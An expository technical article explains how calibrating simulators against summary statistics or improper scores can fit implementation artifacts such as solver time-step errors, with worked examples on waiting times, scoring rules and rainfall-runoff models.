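# When calibrating a simulator fits artifacts of the implementation instead of the target distribution

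## Calibration, summary statistics and Goodhart's law

A simulator is a computer program that generates artificial data from a set of parameters and, usually, a stream of random numbers. Hydrologists use simulators to predict river flow, climate scientists use them to project warming, and developers of self-driving cars use them to test how the cars handle traffic. Most simulators have parameters that nobody can measure directly, so users calibrate the simulator by choosing parameter values, or training the program, to make its output agree with data. The aim is distributional fidelity, meaning that the full distribution of simulated outcomes is close to the target distribution, which is the probability distribution of outcomes in the real world. In practice, users check a few averages or a single score. Agreement on those numbers can improve because the fit has picked up a numerical error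 in the program, a mistake in the data or a quirk of the score, while the simulated distribution stays wrong or moves further from the real one.

### How calibration works

*Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) introduces its subject with the example of a thrown ball. The simulator takes one parameter, the angle of the throw, and returns the distance the ball travels. The force is fixed, but each run adds a random tailwind and a random measurement error, so the same angle gives a different distance each time. *Two-Phase Rapid Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Simulators* (2026) writes this kind of program as a function s(θ, ω), where θ represents the parameters and ω represents all the internal randomness, including the random seed (the number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws).

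With a textbook model, a statistician would fit θ through the likelihood, written p(x | θ): the probability, or probability density, of the observed data x if the parameters are θ. A simulator seldom comes with a formula for it, because many different internal histories can end in the same output. Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe (2019), in *The frontier of simulation-based inference*, define a simulator as a program that takes parameters, draws a series of hidden or "latent" variables z, and then produces x. Its likelihood is an integral over every route the program could have taken:

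p(x | θ) = ∫ p(x, z | θ) dz

*Mining gold from implicit models to improve likelihood-free inference* (2018) illustrates the point with two hidden paths across a lattice that arrive at the same x. For the thrown ball, the integral runs over wind strength and is manageable, but for a particle detector, Cranmer and colleagues put the number of latent variables in the billions. Weather models, the example in *RECAP* (2026), often lack a usable likelihood too. Running such a program draws a sample from the likelihood, but nobody can calculate the likelihood's value.

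Calibration is therefore a loop. The user picks parameter values, runs the simulator, reduces the output to summary statistics (numbers such as a mean, a variance or a collision rate), compares these with the same statistics from real data, and adjusts the parameters. The comparison gives a calibration metric, the score or distance that the user tries to improve in the next round. Summaries are hard to avoid because comparing raw data can require a number of simulations that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. But as Cranmer and colleagues point out, summarizing invariably discards some of the information about θ. Even in the toy example, a distance of 13 metres is compatible with both a low throw and a high one, though not with anything in between.

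The main families of calibration methods differ in how they compare simulations with data and how they adjust the parameters. Least squares minimises the sum of squared differences between simulated and observed values. The method of simulated moments, which comes from econometrics, finds parameters whose simulated means, variances and other moments are closest to those of the data, with a weight on each moment. Approximate Bayesian computation draws parameters from a prior distribution (which values were plausible beforehand) and keeps those whose simulations fall within a set tolerance of the observation. A tighter tolerance gives a more exact answer but rejects nearly every draw. Reinforcement learning treats the score as a reward. The simulator, here usually a neural network, produces rollouts (complete runs from a given starting state), and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring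 rollouts more likely. In all these methods the data affect the parameters through the metric, so anything that changes the metric's value can alter the fitted parameters.

### Where an artifact can sit

An implementation artifact is a feature of the output, the reference data or the score that comes from how someone built it rather than from the process under study. It differs from structural error, a mismatch that no parameter setting can remove because the model's equations or rules are wrong. For example, a river model has a structural error if it omits groundwater in a valley where groundwater matters, but errors caused by a poorly implemented numerical solver are artifacts even when the equations are right.

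Artifacts inside the simulator come from the numerical solver, the time step, rounding and bugs. Suppose a traffic simulator checks for collisions every half second. A car at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres between checks, so it can pass through a stationary car standing broadside across the lane without registering a crash. Someone who tunes the simulated drivers can closely match the collision rate in police records, but only by making the drivers too reckless, to make up for the crashes the simulator misses.

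The reference data can be wrong even when the simulator's code is correct. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, mention wind gauges that read systematically low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate. A storm simulator that matches these gauges perfectly produces storms that are too weak. Mislabelled events also distort the reference data, for instance when tracking errors in driving logs record contact between cars that never touched.

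Calibration can also fit artifacts of the score, which come from its bins, weights and thresholds, and sometimes from another model used as a judge. If a score sorts speeds into bins 10 km/h wide, a simulator in which every car travels at exactly 51 km/h gets the same score as one that spreads the cars realistically between 50 and 60 km/h. If a language model grades simulated conversations and rates long replies highly, calibration will produce simulated people who give long replies.

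*An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) draws part of this distinction by separating a faulty simulator from an essentially sound one with a faulty observation model, meaning a wrong account of how the measurements arise. The repair depends on where the fault lies, since a finer time step won't correct a bad gauge, nor will better gauges correct a coarse bin.

Parameters absorb such faults because an ordinary fit has no other term to account for the discrepancy. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulator that had a known bias and a parameter whose correct value was zero. Minimising the error between simulated and physical outputs forced the parameter to compensate for the bias. A Bayesian fit that estimated a separate bias function alongside the parameter placed the parameter near zero and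 recovered the bias closely. The bias in this example was structural, but minimising squared error would treat errors from an inaccurate solver the same way as a missing term.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's law, the usual name for a measure becoming unreliable when it is optimised, comes from British monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985, recalled in *Whither Now?* (1997) that around 1970 he and his colleagues found a fairly stable statistical relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting direct controls on credit and relying on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, but it held for narrow money. Similar breakdowns occurred in other developed countries,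 and the worst was almost always in the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. Goodhart made this observation in what he later called a "jocular footnote" for a conference in 1975.

In the footnote, Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

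Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, each involving a goal and a proxy for it that people can measure and optimise. In the regressional variant, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it. In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, the intervention itself breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises marks by altering them. In the adversarial variant, a second agent with its own goals breaks the link.

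Goodhart's banks seem to belong mostly to the causal and adversarial variants. The authorities changed the rules, and commercial banks competing for deposits changed their behaviour in response. Calibration seldom works that way. Parameters have no goals, and an optimiser that compares settings by their scores is selecting, which is all that the regressional and extremal variants require. (A causal element does come in if a developer adds a component to the simulator for the sake of the score.)

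In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the simulator's score at setting θ is M(θ) = G(θ) + ξ(θ), where G(θ) is its fidelity and ξ(θ) is the gap between score and fidelity. A search for high M favors settings with high ξ as well as settings with high G. If G and ξ vary independently across settings, with normal distributions of equal variance, then on average ξ accounts for half of the amount by which a setting's score exceeds the mean. A wider search finds higher scores and, with them, a larger gap. This happens even if ξ is identical in every run of a given setting, as a solver error may be, because the search selects on differences between settings. An artifact that adds the same amount to the score at every setting therefore does not affect which setting the search chooses, however large the artifact is.

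The extremal variant matters because people usually learn to trust a score by using it on simulators that nobody has tuned to it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the proxy can then fail. Its relationship to the goal may have been an approximation that holds only near ordinary values, or the relationship may change beyond some boundary, as it does for the wind gauge. A time step can be small enough for the parameter values an expert would pick by hand but far too large for the values an optimiser reaches after a long search, which make the simulated system react faster. The score there mostly reflects solver error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found the behaviour the law predicts in a wide range of environments and reward functions, and it proposes a rule for stopping the optimisation early.

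### How bad it gets under hard optimisation

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that selecting on noise can be merely wasteful or can make the simulator worse, depending on the tail of ξ, meaning how often very large errors occur. They start from the same sum, M = G + ξ, assume that ξ is independent of G, and follow the correlation between M and G among the top fraction α of scores as α shrinks. When G and ξ are both normal, the correlation falls towards zero, but roughly as slowly as 1/√(ln(1/α)), so selection stays useful even when it is very strict, provided the error is small. When G has an upper limit and ξ follows a power law, in which extreme values are rare but far more common than under a normal curve, the correlation among top scores turns negative. As selection tightens, average fidelity rises at first, then falls back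 to the level a random choice would give.

This happens because power-law errors that exceed a threshold overshoot it, on average, by an amount proportional to the threshold. To reach a very high score m, a setting with fidelity g needs an error of at least m − g. Poor settings therefore need larger errors, overshoot further, and fill the very top of the ranking. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule that a score with an overall correlation of 0.9 with the goal can become counterproductive in such cases once selection is stricter than the top 49 per cent. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent. A calibration run that keeps the best of ten thousand settings is far stricter than either limit. However, if the goal has a thicker tail than the error, the score remains an excellent guide even at the extreme.

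The practical concern in calibration is an artifact that can occasionally improve the score enormously. A bug that switches off a penalty can do this, but rounding error rarely can.

The result assumes that fidelity and error are independent, which is doubtful in a simulator because both are functions of the same θ. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. With normal distributions little changes, and the goal keeps rising with the proxy as long as the goal's variance exceeds the error's. The paper also constructs a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal. In that example, optimisation drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. Heavier tails are therefore not always worse when error and fidelity are dependent. The paper leaves the study of such tails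 in real applications to future work.

### Overfitting, misspecification and what the word adds

Overfitting is a fit to the accidents of a particular sample, and more data cures it. Artifacts behave differently. Write Mₙ for the score computed from n observations and n simulator runs, and M∞ for the value it would settle at with unlimited amounts of both. The gap between score and fidelity then has two parts:

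Mₙ − G = (Mₙ − M∞) + (M∞ − G)

The first part is sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. It is easy to remove on the simulated side because, as the chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) observes, one can always run the simulator again, whereas a training set is usually fixed. More data does not reduce the second part, because each new run goes through the same solver and each new label follows the same faulty rule.

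More data can make a calibration look better than it is. In a worked example in *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018), the calibrated parameter distributions narrowed around potentially wrong values as the number of data points rose, and the uncertainty bands on the predictions became too narrow to cover the mismatch with the data. Testing on held-out data, the standard check against overfitting, offers no protection if those data came from the same instruments and are scored the same way. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* describes one possible sign of the problem, which is that fits to data from different experimental conditions may yield contradictory parameter values.

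A sceptic may reply that "Goodhart" is a fashionable label for problems statisticians could already name. El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard overfitting as an instance of the law. An error that no amount of data removes sounds like misspecification, which Deistler and colleagues say occurs when no parameter setting makes the simulations similar to the observed data. Statisticians also have methods for handling misspecification. In *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025) instead estimate a "projection parameter", the setting that minimises a chosen discrepancy between the true distribution and the model's. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) reviews other methods, including summary statistics that stay reliable when the model's assumptions are slightly wrong.

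When the fault is a wrong equation or a bad solver, the sceptic is largely right, and "misspecification" is a more exact term than "Goodhart's law". It fits less well when the fault is in the score, because a biased score can pull the calibration away from the right setting even if the simulator is correctly specified and would reproduce the target distribution there. Misspecification is also a fixed property of a model and its data that exists before any fitting, whereas Goodhart's law concerns the effect of fitting. A score may rank untuned simulators reliably but fail on simulators tuned to it, so the effort spent raising a score is itself a reason to trust it less. Calling the problem Goodhart's law doesn't show how to fix it, though, and somebody still has to find out whether the artifact is in the simulator, the data or the score.

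## Why matching a statistic is not matching a distribution

A fair coin that scores +1 for heads and −1 for tails has mean 0 and variance 1, as does the standard normal distribution. A simulator that only tosses this coin therefore passes any check on the mean and variance of standard normal data. However, it never produces values near 0, and it never produces values below −1 or above 1, which make up about 32 per cent of standard normal draws.

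Matching more statistics rules out some wrong distributions, but others can remain. The fourth moment, the average of x⁴, distinguishes the coin from the standard normal distribution because it is 1 for the coin and 3 for the normal. But a variable that is 0 with probability 2/3, and +√3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each, has the same first five moments as the normal distribution even though it can take only three values.

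If an outcome can take m values, its distribution consists of m probabilities that add up to 1, so m − 1 of them are free. Matching the average of one statistic puts one linear equation on those probabilities, and matching K averages puts K equations on them. If m − 1 is larger than K and every outcome has some chance of occurring in the target, infinitely many distributions match the target's averages. For example, ten rolls of a die have about 60 million possible sequences, so matching the averages of twenty statistics leaves nearly all of the probabilities free.

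A simulator can produce only a limited family of distributions, and within that family matching one statistic can be enough to match the whole distribution. For example, if real and simulated waiting times are both exponential, equal means imply equal distributions, because an exponential distribution has a single parameter. Calibration on a few statistics relies on the real distribution belonging to the simulator's family.

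### Sufficient statistics

A statistic S is sufficient for a parameter θ when anyone who knows S can learn nothing more about θ from the rest of the data. Formally, the distribution of the data x given S(x) does not depend on θ, which is the same as saying that the likelihood splits into two factors:

p(x | θ) = g(S(x), θ) · h(x)

In a hundred tosses of a biased coin, the number of heads is sufficient for the bias because the order of the tosses adds no information about it. *Overview of Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2018) describes a model with two observations in which the full pair, the pair sorted by size and the sum are all sufficient. Keeping only the simulations that exactly match any one of these statistics gives the correct answer, but matching the sum discards the fewest simulations.

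Simulators rarely have a sufficient statistic other than the full dataset, which is trivially sufficient. Statisticians normally find one by studying the likelihood, but Grazian and Fan (2019) point out in *A review of Approximate Bayesian Computation methods via density estimation* that this requires some knowledge of the likelihood function, which the user of a simulator lacks. For some models, no short sufficient statistic exists. According to *Computing Bayes* (2020), this follows "almost by definition" from the complexity of the models to which people apply approximate Bayesian computation.

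According to *Generative Modeling* (2025), approximate Bayesian computation with an insufficient summary is biased no matter how small the tolerance. Adding more statistics recovers some of the lost information, but the share of simulations accepted falls roughly as the tolerance raised to the power of the number of statistics. At a tolerance of 0.1, going from two statistics to six reduces that share from one in a hundred to one in a million, up to a constant factor. One way around this is to train a neural network to estimate the posterior mean of θ (its average value given the data) and use that estimate as the summary, which is the best choice under squared error.

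Even a sufficient statistic is sufficient only relative to a model. *Lack of confidence in ABC model choice* (2011) considers counts from either a Poisson or a geometric distribution. The sum of the counts is sufficient for the parameter of each distribution, but not for telling the two apart. With the same mean of 2, a Poisson distribution has variance 2, while a geometric distribution that starts at zero has variance 6. Including the product of the factorials of the counts as a second statistic makes the pair sufficient across both models. The paper finds such a fix only for formal examples and a few well-structured families, not for realistic problems in general.

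### Waits rounded up to the next time step

Suppose we are calibrating a simulator of waiting times, and real waits, in minutes, are exponential with rate 1. Their mean and variance are both 1, and the share of waits longer than t is e^(−t), so 5.0 per cent exceed 3 minutes. The simulator correctly draws waits from an exponential distribution, and only its rate r is left to calibrate. However, it updates every 0.5 minutes and records each event at the next update, so it rounds each wait up to a multiple of 0.5.

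In each step the event occurs with probability 1 − e^(−r/2). The number of steps until it occurs is geometric, with a mean of one over that probability, and each step lasts 0.5 minutes. It follows that:

mean = 0.5 / (1 − e^(−r/2))

variance = 0.25 · e^(−r/2) / (1 − e^(−r/2))²

At the true rate, the simulated mean is 1.27, not 1. A user who calibrates on the mean will therefore raise the rate until 1 − e^(−r/2) equals one half, at r = 2 ln 2, or about 1.39.

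| | Rate | Mean | Variance | Waits above 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real waits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0% |
| Code at the true rate | 1 | 1.27 | 0.98 | 5.0% |
| Code at the fitted rate | 1.39 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.6% |
| Very fine time step at the fitted rate | 1.39 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.6% |

The fitted simulator has a perfect score, but half the real variance and less than a third of the real share of long waits. The code run at the true rate has a worse score but is far closer on both of the statistics that the user did not check. Its share of waits above 3 minutes matches the real 5.0 per cent exactly because 3 is a multiple of the time step. Above 3.2 minutes, it still gives 5.0 per cent, while the real share is 4.1 per cent. The last row shows the effect of later repairing the code by shortening the time step. This removes the rounding but keeps the fitted rate that compensated for it, so the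 mean drops to 0.72 and the repair looks like a mistake.

The total of the waits is a reasonable summary to choose, because it is sufficient for the rate in both the exponential distribution and its rounded version. But as with the Poisson and geometric counts, the total does not show which of the two distributions the data came from.

The error in the fitted rate depends heavily on which statistic the user matches. Rounding up adds about a quarter of a minute to the average wait but barely changes the variance, so calibrating on the variance alone would have given a rate of 0.99, which is nearly correct. No single rate can match both the mean and the variance, so a user who tried to match both would at least have noticed a problem. The user could do better by rounding the real waits up by the same rule before comparing. The real mean then becomes 1.27, and calibration returns a rate of exactly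 1.

### Selection on noise

The rounding has the same effect in every run. A score computed from a limited number of rollouts also contains random error, so the regressional variant of Goodhart's law applies to it. Imagine 1,000 settings that are all equally good, each scored with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.02. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution:

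E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here Z⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal draw falls with probability p, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. The formula gives 1.57 for ten draws and about 3.25 for 1,000. With 1,000 equally good settings, the one that scores best therefore looks about 0.065 (3.25 × 0.02) better than it is.

The illusory gain depends more on the amount of noise than on the size of the search. Trying a million settings would raise the gain only to about 0.097, while running a hundred times as many rollouts per setting would reduce the standard deviation to 0.002 and the gain to 0.0065. Small searches are also affected. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the expected disappointment at 0.85 standard deviations with three equally good options and at about 2 with thirty. The name comes from decision analysis, where *The Optimizer's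 Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described how choosing the option with the highest estimated value leads to disappointment.

Bailey and his co-authors studied how analysts select investment strategies by testing them on past prices. With five years of data, they advise against trying more than 45 independent configurations. Beyond that, an analyst should expect the best one to show an annualised Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its variability) of 1 even if none of them has any merit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes similar selection on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. Developers could privately test several variants of a model there and publish only the best.

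These calculations assume independent trials. Neighbouring parameter settings tend to behave alike, and settings that share random seeds share much of their noise, so 1,000 settings usually amount to fewer than 1,000 independent draws. The gain of 0.065 is therefore closer to an upper estimate for noise of that size. Rescoring the winning setting with fresh seeds removes the bias from its reported score.

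Some methods deliberately fit the random seed along with the parameters. *Trajectory-Oriented Optimization Via Adaptive Thompson Sampling And Grid Refinement* (2026) deals with epidemic simulators in which the same parameters can produce an outbreak of 100 cases in one run and 1,000 in another. Since an average over such runs may resemble neither, the method searches for pairs of parameter value and seed whose trajectories resemble the recorded epidemic. This is reasonable for someone who needs runs that match the observed past. But an unlikely parameter value can also produce a good match with the right seed, so the parameter value alone is weak evidence about how runs with other seeds would turn out.

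### Proper and improper scores

More rollouts remove noise, but they don't help if a wrong distribution has the best expected score. Statisticians studied this problem first for weather forecasts. A scoring rule S(P, x) gives a reward to a forecaster who announced the distribution P when the outcome turned out to be x. Write S(P, Q) for the average reward when outcomes really follow Q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule proper if

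S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q

and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. Under a strictly proper rule, announcing the true distribution is the only way to get the best expected score.

The logarithmic score, log p(x), is strictly proper, but the linear score, p(x), is improper. Suppose an event occurs 70 per cent of the time. A forecaster who announces probability p has an expected linear score of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which rises from 0.58 at the true probability, p = 0.7, to 0.70 at p = 1. The expected logarithmic score, 0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p), peaks at p = 0.7, where it is −0.61. It falls to −0.76 at p = 0.9 and minus infinity at p = 1. In general, reporting P when the true distribution is Q lowers the expected logarithmic score by S(Q, Q) − S(P, Q) = Σ q log(q/p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when P and Q are the same. *Algorithmic Bayesian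 Epistemology* (2024) notes that, apart from added and multiplied constants, the logarithmic score is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

Calibrating a simulator with an improper score usually gives it too little variety. Gneiting and Raftery show that when the data are standard normal, a uniform distribution on a narrow interval around zero gets a better expected linear score than the true distribution. With an interval from −0.1 to 0.1, the uniform distribution scores 0.40 and the true one 0.28. They find the same fault in the predictive model choice criterion, which adds the squared error of the model's mean to the model's variance, so a model that always outputs the data's mean gets the best value.

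A score that is proper but not strictly proper gives weaker protection, because other distributions can tie with the target. One example is the squared distance between an observation and the simulated mean, which scores the ±1 coin, the standard normal and a constant zero equally because all three have mean zero.

A strictly proper score can also fail through the way people record the data. In a forecasting competition in 2005, the observations were discrete but entrants submitted continuous densities, and the logarithmic score rewarded them for placing artificially tall spikes on the possible values. Gneiting and Raftery write that the problem disappears with scores that use cumulative distributions. The main one is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It also suits simulators because it needs only samples and no density:

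CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the real observation, X and X′ are independent simulator runs, and a lower score is better. The second term offsets the penalty for spread, so collapsing the simulator's output onto one value cannot improve the score.

A strictly proper score is guaranteed to give the right parameter only if some parameter setting reproduces the target distribution. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) includes this condition in its account of estimation. The code that rounds waits fails the condition when the real waits are unrounded. Calibrating it on the CRPS with unlimited data gives a rate of about 1.26, at which 2.3 per cent of waits exceed 3 minutes. That is an improvement on 1.6 per cent, but the rounding still distorts the fitted rate. If the user rounds the real waits in the same way, the simulator can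 reproduce their distribution exactly, and any strictly proper score gives a rate of 1.

*Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* explains that standard Bayesian inference with a wrong model likewise settles on the parameter that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model.

Waghmare and Ziegel add that different proper scores rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with infinite data. For the waits, the code's CRPS is worse than a perfect simulator's by 0.037 at the mean-matching rate of 1.39 and by 0.046 at the true rate. The mean-matched version is closer for waits of between half a minute and a minute and a half, and those count for more in the CRPS than the long waits, where this version is much worse. When every available setting is wrong, which one is more faithful depends on the score, and Waghmare and Ziegel conclude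 that users should choose the score to suit the application.

### Fidelity relative to use

No simulator matches its target in every respect, so perhaps calibrating on a few statistics is enough if they are the ones the user needs. Someone who wants the average wait under present conditions can rely on the code calibrated to the mean, even though it gets the tail of the distribution wrong.

Practitioners often judge a simulator by the purpose it serves. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), which tests defences against disguised uncrewed boats with partly synthetic ship tracks, treats a model's credibility as specific to the decision it supports. It uses its results to choose which checks deserve a more realistic test and does not estimate the probability of detecting an attack. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026) proposes that a simulator of online communities is adequate if its outcome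 rates with and without an intervention are close to the real ones, for the interventions and outcomes of interest.

The mean-matched code meets only half of that criterion. If the event rate doubles, the real mean wait falls from 1 minute to 0.5, but doubling the code's rate from 1.39 to 2.77 lowers its mean wait only to 0.67. The simulator matched the original mean because two errors cancelled, and they no longer cancel at the new rate.

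Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, work out what a simulator has to match when people use it to choose a policy, meaning a rule that selects an action in each situation. The strongest requirement they consider is that whole trajectories have the right distribution under every policy. A weaker one concerns the distribution of the next state after each action. Weaker again is policy-value matching, which requires only that the expected total reward V be nearly right:

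|V(π, real) − V(π, simulated)| ≤ ε for every policy π under consideration

The weakest requirement is that the simulator get the best achievable value right, which Dann and colleagues consider far too weak. In a choice among several slot machines, a simulator could meet this requirement by modeling the best machine correctly and the others arbitrarily badly. It would then be useless if conditions shifted and another machine became the best.

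One argument for policy-value matching uses the example of a room with a television showing static. A simulator that leaves out the static matches the real trajectory distribution very poorly, but every policy earns the same reward in it as in the real room, so it is perfect for choosing a policy. If the simulator has limited capacity, fitting the static can make it less accurate about the things that affect reward. This is a good argument against demanding full distributional fidelity. Policy-value matching is still a high standard, because the value must be right for every policy the user may compare, and calibration normally checks the simulator only under the policy that produced the data.

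The quality of the match also depends on which situations the data cover. Dann and colleagues' guarantees for a fixed dataset include a constant κ, chosen so that no policy visits any state-action pair more than κ times as often as it appears in the data. The bound on the error in V grows in proportion to κ. If a situation makes up one step in 10,000 in the data but one in 100 under a new policy, κ is at least 100. If a policy reaches a situation that is never in the data, the guarantee does not apply.

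Judging a simulator by its intended use therefore works when the user can name the quantities that matter, the simulator gets them right under every policy considered, and the data cover the situations those policies lead to. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) shows how easily a simulator can fail these conditions while looking realistic overall. Suppose half of all customers hesitate, mostly those who end up not buying. A simulator in which buyers and non-buyers hesitate equally often can exactly match the total share of customers who hesitate, but it is no guide for a sales agent that has to treat the two groups differently.

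Optimising inside the simulator makes these conditions hardest to meet, because an optimiser selects policies with high simulated values, including those whose values are high only by error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate on historical data, treatments were randomly assigned, and the analyst fits and evaluates on separate samples. Yet the treatment that the model ranks best has none of its predicted benefit in reality. That treatment lies in a region with little data, where large errors hardly affect average accuracy. The example is stylised, but the paper argues that ordinary linear regression with many variables behaves in much the same way.

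Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator against an opponent that searches for the policy whose real and simulated values differ most. In their experiments on control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

A well-calibrated simulator can also become unfit for use later. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that drift while their operator keeps recalibrating on incoming data. A shop that sells out of its usual order does not learn whether a larger order would have sold too. If demand has changed only at larger order sizes, recalibrating on sales from the usual orders cannot detect the change. The simulator keeps matching the data while the loss from following its recommendations grows with the square of the elapsed time. The shop can detect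 the change only by placing an order the simulator does not recommend, which may leave it with unsold stock if demand has not changed.

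## River-flow models that fitted the errors of their own solver

The rounded waiting times were an invented example, but coarse time steps have distorted working river models in much the same way. Conceptual rainfall-runoff models represent a river basin as a few connected stores of water. Rain fills an upper store representing the soil. Some of it evaporates, some seeps into a lower store representing groundwater, and the rest reaches the river. The parameters describe how much each store can hold and how quickly it drains. Soil and vegetation vary so much within a basin that hydrologists can't get these values from a map, so they calibrate them against records of rainfall and river flow.

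The artifact in this case comes from the numerical solver, the part of the simulator that updates the water stores over time. Researchers can run the same equations on the same data with an accurate solver and an inaccurate one, and any difference between the results comes from the solver.

### Stores, scores and time steps

The models are differential equations of the form

dS/dt = g(S)

where S is the water in the stores, in millimetres averaged over the basin, and g(S) is the rate at which water enters minus the rate at which it leaves. The usual calibration metric is the root-mean-square error (RMSE) between simulated and observed flow, or the Nash–Sutcliffe index, which rescales it:

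RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ (q_sim − q_obs)²]

NS = 1 − (RMSE / σ_obs)²

Here N is the number of time steps and σ_obs is the standard deviation of the observed flows. The index is 1 for a perfect simulation and 0 for one that predicts the average flow every day. For a given flow record, the two scores rank parameter settings identically.

Hydrologists can rarely solve the equations exactly, so the program advances in steps of length Δt, often one day because rainfall records are often daily. The simplest method is the explicit Euler scheme, which calculates the rate of change at the start of the step and applies it to the whole step. The implicit Euler scheme uses the rate at the end of the step:

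explicit: Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ + Δt · g(Sₙ)

implicit: Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ + Δt · g(Sₙ₊₁)

The implicit formula has the unknown Sₙ₊₁ on both sides, so the program must solve for it by repeated approximation, which takes more computing time per step.

Consider a store that receives no rain and drains at a rate proportional to its contents, so that g(S) = −kS. Over one step, the exact solution multiplies the storage by e^(−kΔt), the explicit scheme by 1 − kΔt, and the implicit scheme by 1/(1 + kΔt). For a slow store with k = 0.1 per day and a daily step, these factors are 0.905, 0.900 and 0.909, and the choice of scheme hardly matters. For a fast store with k = 2.5 per day, it matters a great deal:

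| Storage in mm | Start | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 100 | 8.2 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Explicit Euler | 100 | −150 | 225 | −337.5 |
| Implicit Euler | 100 | 28.6 | 8.2 | 2.3 |

The explicit scheme applies the initial outflow of 250 mm per day for the whole day, although the store holds only 100 mm. Storage goes negative whenever kΔt exceeds 1, and the swings grow from step to step once kΔt exceeds 2. Programs often reset negative stores to zero, which removes the negative values but not the underlying error. The implicit scheme is stable and never removes more water than the store holds, however long the step, but it drains this store too slowly.

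When the error is milder, calibration can hide it completely on dry days. Suppose the true rate is k = 1 per day, so the store keeps 36.8 per cent of its water from one dry day to the next. With a daily step, the explicit scheme reproduces this if k is 0.63, and the implicit scheme if k is 1.72. Both then match the outflow on every dry day, although their rates differ by a factor of 2.7. But if 50 mm of steady rain falls on the empty store in one day, 18.4 mm should drain out that day. The fitted explicit scheme releases nothing, and the fitted implicit scheme releases 31.6 mm.

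### Eight solvers for the same equations

Kavetski and Clark (2010), in *Ancient numerical daemons of conceptual hydrological modeling*, measured the effect of such errors on complete models. They took six models from FUSE (the Framework for Understanding Structural Errors), a toolkit for building rainfall-runoff models from interchangeable parts, and applied them to 13 basins. One was the Mahurangi in New Zealand, which covers 47 square kilometres, and the other 12 were in the United States and ranged from wet to dry.

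The study compared eight time-stepping schemes. Five used a fixed daily step: the explicit and implicit Euler schemes, a semi-implicit version that needs less computation, and two Heun schemes, which average the rates at the start and end of the step. The other three were adaptive, shortening the step wherever their estimated error was too large, and one of them served as a nearly exact reference. Every scheme ran with the same 10,000 parameter sets in the sensitivity analysis and the same 100 starting points in the main optimisation test, so the differences between schemes could not come from different samples.

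Plotting the Nash–Sutcliffe index as a surface above two of the parameters, with the best fits at the top, shows how solver errors distort calibration. For the model FUSE-536 in the Mahurangi basin, the accurately solved equations gave a smooth surface. The fixed-step explicit schemes gave a rough one with its peak in a different place, and they scored badly across regions where the accurate solution fitted well. Kavetski and Clark traced part of this to a parameter that controls surface runoff. At low values it lets more rain into the soil, and the upper store then fills and drains too quickly for a daily explicit step, so solver errors caused the poor scores there.

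The distortion also skewed sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much of the variation in a score each parameter accounts for. Modellers use it to find out which parameters matter. In two of the six models, the rate of interflow (water moving sideways through the soil) had far more influence under the explicit schemes than under the accurate ones. Kavetski and Clark concluded that the analysis was "effectively measuring the sensitivity of truncation errors", the errors from replacing continuous change with finite steps. Implicit Euler, although not very accurate, gave nearly the same sensitivities as the reference in almost every case.

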